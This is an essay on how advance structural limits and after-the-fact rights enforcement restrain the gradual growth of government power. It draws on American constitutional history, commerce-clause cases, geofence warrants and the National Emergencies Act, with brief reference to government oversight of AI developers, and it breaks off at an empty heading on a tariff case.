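# Limits Built in Advance and Rights Enforced Afterwards: How Each Checks the Gradual Growth of State Power, and What This Means for AI Oversight

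## Two ways to limit a government, and why small steps are hard to stop

A constitution can limit a government in two ways. Structural limits set in advance who may use a power, by what procedure, within what scope and for how long. Rights protections bar the government from certain acts against people and companies, who can enforce these protections in court. Modern constitutions use both, and the debate over which restrains governments more is at least as old as James Madison's doubts about rights that exist only on paper.

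The argument matters most when power grows by small steps, since each step can look reasonable when judged in isolation. Artificial intelligence has made the argument topical again because governments want authority to obtain information from the developers of the most capable AI systems, to test those systems and sometimes to restrict them. They usually gain such authority one statute or order at a time.

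Protections differ in when they operate as well as in what they consist of. An ex ante protection works before officials use a power, and nobody has to complain. An ex post protection works only after officials have used the power and someone has challenged them. Some structural protections are ex ante and others are ex post, and the same is true of rights.

| | Ex ante (before officials use the power) | Ex post (after they use it and someone objects) |
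|---|---|---|
| **Structural limit** | A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it | A lawsuit claims that an agency exceeded the powers the legislature gave it |
| **Rights protection** | A warrant requirement makes police persuade a judge before they search | A person whom police searched unlawfully sues for damages |

A sunset clause ends a power automatically unless the legislature renews it, so nobody has to be harmed or go to court first. A lawsuit claiming that an agency exceeded its powers also enforces a structural rule, but only after the agency has acted. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (Alston and Carugati, 2026) describes one such case. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash, software that hides the link between the sender and the receiver of a cryptocurrency payment. In 2024, after the sanction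 had been in force for about two years, a federal appeals court overturned it in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court held that self-running code that nobody can alter is not "property" under the statute the Treasury had used. The challengers won because the agency lacked the power to impose the sanction, and the court did not rule that they had a right to private payments.

On the rights side, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes the constitutional rule that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause". This check comes before the search, but Jason Hong, a computer scientist interviewed in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026), calls it "a pretty low bar" because judges approve the overwhelming majority of warrant applications. Damages come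 after the search, when the most a court can do is order someone to pay for it.

### What a court needs before it can act

An ex post protection has no effect until someone invokes it, and American federal courts will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. According to FindLaw's *Article III Standing Requirements*, the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent and particular to them, that the challenged conduct caused it, and that a court order could put it right. *Article III Standing*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that an artificially tight version of this test makes privacy rights harder to enforce. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), for example, the Supreme Court turned away people who could not show that a secret program had monitored them.

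Citizens do not have standing to sue over a breach of the constitution that wrongs them only in the abstract. Justia's *Substantial Interest* describes a group of citizens who argued that members of Congress could not also serve in the military reserves. The courts refused to hear them because their only stake was the interest all citizens share in constitutional government. A concrete harm can still give standing, however many people share it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation* (2019) warns that legislators may also lack standing, even when they sue over their own powers. A structural limit that depends on a lawsuit can therefore be hard to enforce, even for the institution whose powers it protects.

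According to Pushaw (2024), the Supreme Court limits who may sue because it believes judges should remedy actual injuries and leave policy to the elected branches. Pushaw himself finds the Court's tests for this so malleable that judges can use them to reach the result they want. Congress also helps decide who may sue a federal agency, and Open Casebook notes that Congress can let almost anyone sue by authorizing "citizen suits".

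The dispute must also be ripe. A court will usually decline to rule on a power that officials have announced but not yet used, or on a harm that depends on events that may never happen. And there must be a remedy, so that winning would change something.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how long this can take. The case concerned geofence warrants, which let police draw a boundary around a crime scene and require a company to hand over data on the phones inside it. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. One of them, from June 2019, covered a 150-metre radius around a Virginia credit union after a robbery there. Google returned anonymized data on 19 users, by Macdonald's account, and after some narrowing gave the police three names. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, so he was the only one of the 19 with a trial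 at which to object. He asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under an exception for officers who act in good faith.

Seven years after police acquired the data, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that acquiring it was a search, and that such a search generally requires a warrant. It left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that "not one iota" of the opinion would affect the outcome for Chatrie (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). Google had already moved the data onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. The ruling came too late for the people caught in the sweeps of 2016 to 2020, though it may still matter for other companies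 that hold location records and for other kinds of surveillance.

*Chatrie* does help against small steps. The government had argued that a short stretch of location data was too little to count as a search. The Court replied that it had never understood Fourth Amendment protection to begin only once an intrusion "goes too far". A right like this protects against even a very small intrusion, if it is the kind the right covers. But it gives a judge no particular reason to consider the other powers the police already hold.

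### How power grows by steps

The best-known account of stepwise growth is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He traced much of the growth of the US federal government in the twentieth century to the two world wars and the Great Depression. Econlib's *Government Growth* explains that much of the wartime expansion ended with the wars, but some stayed, so each episode left government permanently larger. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. The remaining expansion persisted through statutes, administrative decisions and judicial rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Because judicial rulings can preserve an expansion, courts can entrench a step as well as undo it.

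Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, treat ideology and the existing constraints on government as parts of the theory alongside crisis. Critics have asked whether crisis is needed at all. In a blog debate on Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars but still developed a big government. Bryan Caplan, another economist, answered that Sweden lived through the crises without the fighting, and that its figures show a partial retreat after 1945, as a ratchet would predict. That reply defends the theory but makes it harder to test, because few countries remain for comparison if a neutral country counts as having had the war. It is safer to conclude that crises speed up a growth in government that also has other causes.

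The legal scholar Eugene Volokh is the better guide to government growth in ordinary times. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2002) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. One of the mechanisms he identifies is cost.

Suppose a city is considering street cameras. Twenty per cent of voters want none, 20 per cent want plain cameras with quickly erased tapes and no face recognition, and 60 per cent would like face recognition and permanent archives as well. In each group that likes cameras, 30 per cent vote no because of the price. The full system fails with 42 per cent of the vote, but plain cameras, which both groups support, pass with 56 per cent. Once the cameras are up and paid for, the price is no longer an objection, so the full system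 passes with 60 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The moderates who voted for plain cameras have helped to bring about the full system they opposed.

Enforcement can produce the same trap. Some voters mildly dislike a ban but dislike seeing a ban ignored even more, so once a lenient ban exists they vote for strict enforcement. In Volokh's marijuana example, any change in the law needs 55 per cent of the vote. A strict ban proposed at the start gets only 50 per cent and fails, but a lenient ban gets 60 and passes. The strict ban then gets 60 as well. Repeal would get only 50, so the strict ban stays.

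Voters also overlook small changes. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, Volokh writes that people have little time for policy and prefer to spend it on big questions, that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step, and that on minor matters the public tends to defer to institutions it trusts. But he notes that people who oppose every tax rise might resist ten small rises more than one large one. He also doesn't think the risk of slippage is reason enough to reject a first step, since societies accept police departments despite knowing what a police force can become.

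His remedy matters to the choice between designs because a firm limit on government can make modest regulation easier to pass. Without such a limit, A may fail even though most people favour it, because too many of them fear it will lead to B. If a constitution rules out B, moderates can vote for A without that fear.

### Why corrections fall behind

In a paper presented at an institutional economics conference in July 2026, Alston and Carugati apply the ratchet to what a state can see. They use "legibility" for what the state can reliably observe and act on, and "opacity" for the degree to which people actually remain out of its view. New technology raises legibility in jumps. Legislatures and courts correct the excess afterwards, but Alston and Carugati find three defects in these corrections.

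Corrections come late and do not undo what officials did in the meantime. Congress enacted section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001 and renewed it repeatedly. By 2006 the government was using it to collect telephone records in bulk. The public found out in June 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015 but left in place the records the government had already assembled. Corrections are also incomplete, because data that one agency gathered for one purpose passes to another agency with a different purpose. A recent lawsuit alleges that Oregon's state police let federal immigration authorities query state databases for years, in tension with the state's sanctuary law.

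This case shows that limits built in advance can fail, as well as rights enforced afterwards. Section 215 came up for renewal repeatedly, and a special court had re-approved the collection program more than thirty times before the public knew of it. Neither of these advance checks stopped the program. An expiry date that ends the authority to collect data but doesn't cover data already collected leaves the same gap as a late court ruling.

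The paper's central claim is that mistakes that give the state too much information last longer than mistakes that give it too little. Alston and Carugati accept that corrections can succeed, and that courts and legislatures sometimes restrain the state too much. But an excess of privacy is easy to undo, by collecting again or revising the rule, while data already gathered survives. So even a corrector who errs equally often in each direction will let society become more legible to the state over time. If *O(t)* is the level of opacity at time *t*, the ratchet means that d*O*/d*t* is negative. They think that in the digital era the second derivative is negative too, so opacity falls faster and faster, and correction at any fixed pace eventually cannot keep up.

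The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the premise is not secure. They put no numbers on *O*, and their evidence is a series of mostly American episodes, with no count of how often a correction held. Their own account of encryption counts against the premise. Encrypted messaging has spread rapidly since 2013, and none of the bills to force access to it has become law. Public objection also led some towns to refuse or remove automated licence plate readers, and Oregon's comprehensive statute on them took effect in March 2026. But by then a single vendor founded in 2017 had placed roughly 90,000 of them.

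### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a government acquires powers over an industry one at a time, first to require reports, then to inspect, then to license. Each power brings a benefit of 10, but *n* powers together do harm of *n*² because they combine. Reports, for example, are more useful to an official who can also inspect. The net value of *n* powers is therefore 10*n* − *n*².

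| Powers in force | Harm | Net value if each brings 10 | Net value if each brings 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | −200 | 0 |

A court that reviews each new power as though it were the first will see harm of 1 against a benefit of 10, and will uphold the power every time. The public is ahead by 25 at five powers, has gained nothing at ten, and is 200 worse off at twenty. Each judgment is correct on its own terms, but it ignores the powers already in force. The *n*th power adds harm of 2*n* − 1, so the sixth adds 11, which is more than its benefit of 10. A judge could see this only by counting the five earlier powers.

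A structural cap of five powers stops government growth at the best point without anyone having to sue. But whoever wrote the cap had to guess how much each power would benefit the public. If each power is actually worth 20, the best number is ten, with a net value of 100, and the cap limits the public to 75.

Much of this depends on harm growing with the square of the number of powers. If each power added just one unit of harm, the court that looked at each power alone would be right every time, and the cap would only do damage. The case for limits in advance is therefore strongest where powers reinforce one another, and weakest where they do not or where nobody can yet tell what a power is worth. A legislature that finds the cap too tight can also raise it from five to six when the sixth power looks worth having, so the cap itself can be loosened in small steps.

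## The American founders' reliance on listed powers

The United States Constitution began as a cap of this sort. The draft that a convention in Philadelphia finished in September 1787 gave Congress a list of powers, such as taxing, raising armies and regulating commerce among the states, but included no bill of rights. For the next two years Americans argued about whether the list alone would restrain the new government. Several already worried that its power would grow by small steps, though they disagreed about who would take them.

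### The argument of 1787 to 1789

Alexander Hamilton thought the list made a bill of rights unnecessary. In *Federalist, no. 84* (1788), one of the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote to win ratification, he asked why anyone should declare that "things shall not be done which there is no power to do". He reasoned that the Constitution gave Congress no power over the press, so a clause protecting the press would guard against nothing. It might even do harm, because an ambitious official could argue that nobody forbids the abuse of a power that does not exist, so the clause must imply some power to regulate newspapers.

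A footnote in the same essay deals more directly with gradual change. Some people feared that Congress would tax newspapers out of existence. Hamilton replied that a press clause would not help, because nobody could claim that every duty on newspapers, however low, violated press freedom. Britain taxed its newspapers and still had a free press. If some duty is lawful, how high it may go depends on the legislature and public opinion, not on a declaration of press freedom. A government can therefore weaken a vaguely defined right in small steps, just as it can expand a vaguely worded power.

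Madison distrusted written limits of both kinds. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he applied the phrase "parchment barriers", which people now attach to bills of rights, to the boundaries between legislature, executive and courts. Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, but its judges and executive depended on the legislature for their pay, so the legislature took over decisions that belonged to them and met no effective resistance. In Pennsylvania a council of censors, whose job was to look for breaches of the state constitution, reported in 1783 and 1784 that legislators had broken two precise rules by passing a great many laws without first printing the bills for the public and by altering judges' salaries that the constitution fixed.

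Five days later, Madison proposed his remedy in *The Federalist 51*. He wrote that the best security against a "gradual concentration" of power was to give the officials in each department the means and a personal motive to resist the others. The federal and state governments would watch each other in the same way. Under this design nobody has to sue, because each official defends his own powers every day.

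In October 1788, after enough states had ratified the Constitution for it to take effect, Madison wrote to Thomas Jefferson that he had always favoured a bill of rights but did not think it very important (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson, 17 October 1788*). Experience, he argued, showed that such bills fail when people most need them. In Virginia he had seen legislators violate the state's own bill of rights whenever popular feeling ran against it. He reasoned that a declared right can rally the people against a king, but in a republic the majority holds the power and usually commits the violations, so there is no stronger force to appeal to.

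Madison conceded that a succession of rulers might subvert liberty by "gradual & well-timed advances", and that a bill of rights would then give the public a standard to judge them by. But he saw no such tendency in America, and he rejected the common view that power always grows. He thought that a government above a certain strength keeps gaining power, while one below it keeps losing authority until disorder brings a sudden swing to too much power. If he was right, a limit that is too tight can cause the excessive power it was meant to prevent. He also advised against absolute bans that an emergency might override, because repeated breaches would make them ineffective in ordinary times too.

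Opponents of ratification expected the listed federal powers to expand. One of them, writing in New York as Brutus, warned in *Brutus I* (October 1787) that the clause letting Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers could justify almost any law. *Brutus, no. 11* (January 1788) argues that judges would side with federal power because the Constitution grants its main powers in indefinite terms and because every extension of federal law gives federal courts more business and importance.

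*Brutus, no. 15* (March 1788) predicted that courts would extend federal power "gradually, and by insensible degrees", in disputes between individuals that the public would hardly hear about. Each decision would become a precedent for the next, and a whole series might be complete before anyone noticed. Brutus wanted the legislature to have the last word on what the Constitution means, because voters can remove legislators. He was wrong to expect the states to disappear. Teaching American History's *Brutus XV* calls that fear overwrought, since the national government cannot function without them.

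Jefferson took the opposite view of judges. In his March 1789 reply to Madison, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he wrote that Madison had left out a strong argument for a bill of rights, "the legal check which it puts into the hands of the judiciary". A declaration would also give the states a text by which to judge federal acts. He accepted that it would sometimes fail, but compared it to an extra brace, which often keeps up a building that would have fallen without it. He also thought that a bill of rights might cramp useful government, but that this harm would be short-lived and easy to repair, whereas the harm from having none would be permanent and steadily get worse. Alston and Carugati's claim about information rests on the same asymmetry.

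Madison later sponsored the amendments in the First Congress. George Washington University's *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* attributes his change of heart mainly to politics, with some influence from Jefferson. The country ended up with both kinds of limit, both enforced by judges. Jefferson came to regret the judges' reach, and in 1819 he complained in *Thomas Jefferson, to Spencer Roane* that the judiciary was "still driving us into consolidation", which is nearly what Brutus had predicted.

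### From lines of kind to questions of degree

For about fifty years after Congress began to use its commerce power seriously, in 1887, the Supreme Court often limited that power according to the kind of activity being regulated. The Court treated farming, mining and manufacturing as local matters, which Congress could regulate only if they affected interstate commerce "directly". In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) it said that the size of the effect made no difference. These distinctions did restrain Congress, but they also led the Court to strike down a federal law against child labour in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), a decision it did not overrule until 1941.

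The Supreme Court abandoned these distinctions in *Wickard v. Filburn*, a 1942 case about a wheat farmer. The facts here come from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion (1942). To keep prices up, the federal government gave each wheat farm a quota. Roscoe Filburn, who kept dairy cattle and poultry in Ohio, had an allotment of 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop. He sowed 23 acres and harvested 239 bushels from the extra 11.9. After he planted but before he harvested, Congress raised the penalty from 15 cents a bushel to 49 cents, so he owed $117.11 instead of $35.85. The quota covered wheat that a farmer fed to his own animals or baked into his own bread. Filburn argued that growing and eating wheat on one farm was not commerce among the states.

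Jackson conceded that no earlier decision had let Congress regulate production when none of the output was meant for interstate commerce. He upheld the penalty through what lawyers now call the aggregation rule. A farmer who feeds his own wheat to his hens buys less wheat. One farmer's effect on the national price is trivial, but the Court considered the combined effect of all farmers in the same position. The amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied by more than 20 per cent of average production, which was enough to move the price.

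The rule makes it easy for Congress to win, because in a large country *N* is large for almost any activity. The Court added up what farmers did but had no reason to add up what Congress had done, so it judged each new statute on its own. Jackson relied on Chief Justice John Marshall's view that effective limits on the commerce power must come from the political process. In a footnote he quoted an earlier opinion saying that the test was "necessarily one of degree", and that the Constitution's great concepts do not supply mathematical formulas. The constitutional test set no numerical limit, although the farm statute did, exempting farms with no more than 15 acres of wheat.

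In fairness to the Court, Filburn was not obviously a victim. Farmers in the program received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents, and 81 per cent of those voting in a referendum had approved the quotas.

More than fifty years passed before the Court found a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which concerned a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government argued that gun violence raises insurance costs and damages education, and that a badly educated workforce damages the economy. The Court held, five to four, that this reasoning would leave nothing beyond Congress's reach, and that aggregation applies to economic activity, which does not include carrying a gun. Congress then passed the ban again, limited to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce. Nearly every gun in America fits that description, so the new wording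 barely narrowed the ban.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court showed how broadly it could read "economic." Two Californians grew or used marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed, and neither sold it. Six justices ruled against them. The majority opinion relied heavily on *Wickard* in reasoning that home-grown marijuana, like home-grown wheat, affects a national market when all of it is counted together. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the necessary-and-proper clause, which Brutus had singled out in 1787. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that if Congress could regulate this, it could regulate virtually anything.

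*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) tested a law that required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Five justices said the commerce power lets Congress regulate activity, but not order people who are doing nothing to buy something. This was a real limit, and it again rested on a difference in kind rather than degree. But Chief Justice John Roberts, one of the five, joined four other justices to uphold the penalty as a tax. A limit on one listed power constrains Congress very little if another listed power lets it achieve the same result.

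*Lopez* and *NFIB* each refused Congress a further step and left *Wickard* standing, as Higgs's ratchet would predict.

### Congress giving its powers away

Madison designed his system of rival branches to stop one branch from taking another's powers. It works less well when a branch gives up its powers willingly. Legislators may prefer to let an agency make a contentious decision and take the blame, and then their ambition gives them no motive to resist.

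The non-delegation doctrine is supposed to cover this case. It forbids Congress to transfer legislative power, but Congress may give an agency discretion if it also provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court accepts a principle as intelligible if the statute tells the agency what broad goal to serve and how far its power extends. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935, during its resistance to the New Deal. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), four justices signalled support for a stricter test, and commentators began to expect a revival.

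In June 2025, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) subsidizes phone and internet service for people who might otherwise go without. The FCC collects contributions from telecommunications companies, and a private company helps it work out the rate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had struck the scheme down on an unusual ground, as the law firm Weil explains in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025). Congress had delegated power to the FCC, and the FCC had relied on the company. The appeals court held that the two together violated the Constitution even if neither did so alone.

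The Fifth Circuit's theory applied cumulative review to a structural limit, and the Supreme Court rejected it by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned for the majority that the rules on delegating to agencies and to private bodies guard against different things, so combining two acceptable arrangements does not make a forbidden one. Her reasoning holds if the two transfers do separate harms, but not if a private company's advice matters more when the agency it advises has wide discretion. The Fifth Circuit's theory at least allowed a court to consider that possibility.

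The challengers also argued that Congress must set a numerical limit on every program that raises revenue. Kagan rejected that argument, according to *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal. The statute lets the FCC collect what is "sufficient" to support universal service, and the majority found that limit adequate. A required number might not have achieved much, since Congress could set it too high to matter. But "sufficient" lets the charge rise as the program it pays for grows. Courts can still restrain agencies by reading their statutes narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with tariffs in 2026, though Congress can undo such a ruling by passing a clearer statute.

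### Why the list gave way

Much of the trouble lies in the wording. "Commerce among the several States" and "necessary and proper" set no numerical limit, so a judge who wants to block a further expansion of federal power has to explain why it differs from the last one. The Constitution's few numerical limits have lasted better. It forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and Congress still complies, but complying is easy because Congress votes military funding every year anyway. A precise rule makes a breach easy to see, but someone still has to object. Pennsylvania's legislators had broken equally exact rules when obeying them was inconvenient.

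The way the list was enforced weakened it further. A statute binds people from the day it takes effect, and a court considers whether Congress had the power to pass it only when someone like Filburn breaks the rule and sues. The list is therefore a structural limit that mostly works after the fact, one dispute at a time. Brutus foresaw this, but Hamilton wrote as if the lack of a power would itself stop Congress from acting.

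A more favourable reading of the same history is that the public wanted the listed powers to expand. A list drawn up for a farming republic may have been too narrow for a national industrial economy, and amending it is hard because an amendment needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Americans did amend the Constitution to permit a federal income tax after the Supreme Court struck one down in 1895, but it took until 1913. During the Depression, few people were willing to wait eighteen years. It was quicker for the Court to reinterpret the commerce power, but this meant that nobody had to say where the new limit lay, whereas an amendment would have had to put one in writing.

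### Do rights on paper do better?

Madison's evidence that bills of rights fail came from a few American states. The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested the claim across 186 countries in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). For six rights, they asked whether governments behave better where the constitution contains them.

Simply comparing countries that have a right with those that do not would mislead, because countries that adopt a right may already differ from the others. To address this, Chilton and Versteeg treated all the rights in a country's constitution as evidence of its preferences, much as political scientists infer a legislator's views from a voting record. They gave each country a score for each year and used it to estimate how likely that country was to have a particular right. Then they compared countries that had the right with countries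 that were about as likely to have it but did not.

Constitutional protection was associated with better treatment in practice for rights that people exercise through organizations, such as religious freedom and the rights to form unions and political parties, but not for rights that people hold individually, such as free speech and the ban on torture. Chilton and Versteeg's 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, develops this argument with case studies and survey experiments. A church or a union has members, money and leaders who notice violations and can make them harder for the government to carry out. Scattered individuals usually have none of these. Chilton and Versteeg describe organizational rights as speed bumps because even organized groups cannot stop a government that is determined to repress them.

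Madison told Jefferson that Virginia's legislature would have set up a religious establishment, despite the state's bill of rights, if it had found the majority support it expected. The written right did not protect Baptists and Presbyterians by itself, but they were organized enough to petition in large numbers and show legislators that most people did not support the plan. The 19 people whose phones were near a Virginia credit union in 2019 had no such organization and did not know that they had anything in common.

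Matching on constitutional texts removes only the differences that appear in those texts. Strong unions, for example, might lead a country both to write down union rights and to respect them, even if the written rights have no effect. Researchers measure government behaviour with scores that coders assign from human-rights reports, and a small encroachment may never change such a score. Failing to find an effect for individual rights doesn't prove that there is none, and an average over 186 countries is weak evidence about a country with old and independent courts. Chilton and Versteeg also didn't compare rights with structural limits, so their results support Madison's doubt about some rights but give no reason to think that a list of powers would have done better.

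### Why any written limit holds

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson takes up that last question in *Parchment and Politics* (2011). He asks why rules about structure should restrain officials if written rights do not. A president or a majority strong enough to violate a right is presumably strong enough to ignore a rule about procedure. Madison's answer was that officials' ambition would lead them to defend their offices, which assumes that they care most about the power of their office. Levinson and Richard Pildes had already argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American officials are usually more loyal to their party than to their office, so Congress resists a president mainly when the other party controls it.

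Levinson's explanation for why limits hold applies to both kinds. People need some settled way of making decisions, and most would rather keep an imperfect arrangement than fight over a new one. Once it exists, they build careers, parties and businesses around it, so they have something to lose if it ends. A limit lasts as long as enough powerful people expect to do better with it than without it. In *Rights and Votes* (2012) he argues that a threatened group can protect itself either with rights, which rule out certain outcomes, or with votes, which give it a share in the decision, and that each can often replace the other. Both depend on the same political support. After the Civil War the Constitution promised Black Americans equal protection and then the vote, but by the early twentieth century the Southern states had largely nullified both promises.

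This account helps to explain why small steps are so effective against a vague limit. People can defend a limit together only if they see at the same moment that someone has crossed it. When Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1937 for power to appoint up to six extra Supreme Court justices, everyone could see what he was doing, and the Senate refused him even though his own party held a large majority there. By contrast, when a farm quota was extended to cover chicken feed, hardly anyone except Filburn had a reason to object.

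## Emergency powers: expiry dates, vetoes and rising majorities

An expiry date can get around this problem, because whoever wants to keep the power has to say so before it expires. Legislatures often attach such dates to surveillance laws and emergency powers. Emergency powers are the harder test, because an official who wants to keep them can usually point to a threat.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

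In the early 1970s the US Senate set up a committee to study what would happen if the country ended its one known state of emergency, which President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found four in effect, including one from a postal strike in 1970. They had continued because no rule required anyone to end them. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end the old emergencies and control new ones.

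The president starts the process by declaring an emergency and publishing the declaration. The Act does not define an emergency or grant any powers itself. A declaration activates powers that Congress has granted in various other statutes. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* calls these powers, which include waiving the rules on dumping garbage at sea, a "buffet".

The emergency then ends on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before that date, publishes a notice and tells Congress that it will continue. Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it. The original Act allowed Congress to end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both houses and does not go to the president, so he could not veto it. A fast track gave a committee 15 days to report the resolution and the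 full chamber three more days to vote.

The annual expiry date has ended some emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists a swine flu emergency from 2009 and a critical minerals emergency from 2020 that no president renewed or formally ended. But the president, who holds the power, also decides whether it continues. For Congress this amounts to tacit renewal, in which a power continues unless legislators act to stop it. Nobody enforces the date either. President Obama renewed an emergency over Iran early, in January 2017, and the next notice came only in March 2018. By the Brennan Center's count, the emergency had lapsed two months before President Trump renewed it.

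The six-month duty has had almost no effect. In 1980, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, who had helped lead the inquiry that produced the Act, met twice to consider the emergency over Iran. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or a committee discussing whether to end any other emergency until 2005. Congress now treats the duty as an opportunity to vote if a member introduces a resolution, and the Act provides no penalty for ignoring the duty.

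### How a deportation case reversed the burden

Congress lost its veto-proof resolution because of an immigration case. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after he overstayed a student visa, but in 1975 the House of Representatives overruled the judge by passing a resolution on its own, as a statute then allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that Congress can change someone's legal position only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 other statutory provisions that this reasoning would invalidate.

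Chadha was personally harmed and enforced a structural rule after it was broken, as its design requires, but in doing so he disabled another structural rule. Nobody in his case had any reason to ask whether Congress would have granted emergency powers without a way to take them back.

In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that little would be lost. He said that if majorities in both houses wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, they would be "at the same point of impasse" either way, and Congress could override the veto or refuse to fund the president's actions. That was a fair description of the law after *Chadha*, but under the 1976 design those majorities would have ended the emergency. If everybody voted, ending one against the president's wishes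 took 218 representatives and 51 senators under that design, compared with 290 and 67 now. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if every member of the House opposes it.

Trump's emergency at the southern border tested the new arrangement. He declared it on 15 February 2019, after Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall, and used it to redirect military construction funds. Congress voted twice that year to end it, and he vetoed both resolutions.

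| Vote in 2019 | To end the emergency | To keep it | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 26 February | 245 | 182 | Majority |
| Senate, 14 March | 59 | 41 | Majority |
| House, 26 March (override) | 248 | 181 | 286 |
| Senate, 25 September | 54 | 41 | Majority |
| House, 27 September | 236 | 174 | Majority |
| Senate, 17 October (override) | 53 | 36 | 60 |

Under the 1976 rules the emergency would have ended on 14 March, 27 days after it began. Instead it lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021. Mathias's other safeguard, control of spending, did not help because President Trump had declared the emergency to bypass a spending decision.

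The votes may overstate how many legislators wanted the emergency to end. A Republican senator who expected the veto to hold could vote against the president and still expect the wall to go ahead. Some of the 12 who voted against him might have hesitated if their votes would have ended the emergency.

House leaders have also found ways to switch off the fast track. In 2019, although Democrats wanted to end the border emergency, they passed a rule that the fast track would not apply to later resolutions. In 2021 the House did the same for the Covid-19 emergency. The Senate voted to end that emergency in March 2022, by 48 to 47, and again in November, by 62 to 36, but the House took up neither resolution. In March 2025 the Republican-controlled House resolved that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the president's first tariff emergencies.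 Because the fast track's deadline is measured in days, the House could avoid it by changing which days counted.

Congress has ended only one emergency by resolution under the National Emergencies Act. That was the Covid-19 emergency, which ended in April 2023 because President Biden signed the resolution.

Some of this inactivity has an innocent explanation. Many emergencies last for decades because Congress is content with the sanctions that rest on them and has never put those sanctions in an ordinary statute. In July 2023 the House voted on whether to end five old emergencies that underpin sanctions, concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. Between 26 and 30 members voted to end each one, and at least 381 voted to keep it.

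### How many there are, and how they grow

The Brennan Center lists 91 emergency declarations up to 24 June 2026. About 47 were still in force, and the status of several others was unclear. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of November 1979. Trump declared another emergency, covering the electricity grid, on 26 August 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the number now in force is probably in the high forties. Declarations have also become more frequent. By December 2025 Trump had declared 21 emergencies in his two terms, compared with 11 by Biden in four years and 12 by Obama in eight, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

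Counting declarations misses much of the growth, because a president can add new measures to an old emergency without declaring another. In 2015 Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking. In October 2023 Biden's executive order on AI used that emergency as the basis for a plan to make American cloud companies report when foreigners trained powerful AI models on their machines. Nobody in 2015 had voted on this plan or had AI training in mind. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

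Presidents have now renewed the emergency that President Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 twenty-five times. Bush also issued a companion order that month on terrorist financing. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official in the years that followed, on how that framework became permanent: "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She added that nobody had written those powers with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind. Her account fits the ratchet well, because each annual decision is small, and the official who makes it would be blamed if an attack followed a lapse but not for renewing the powers for another year.

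### The tariff case

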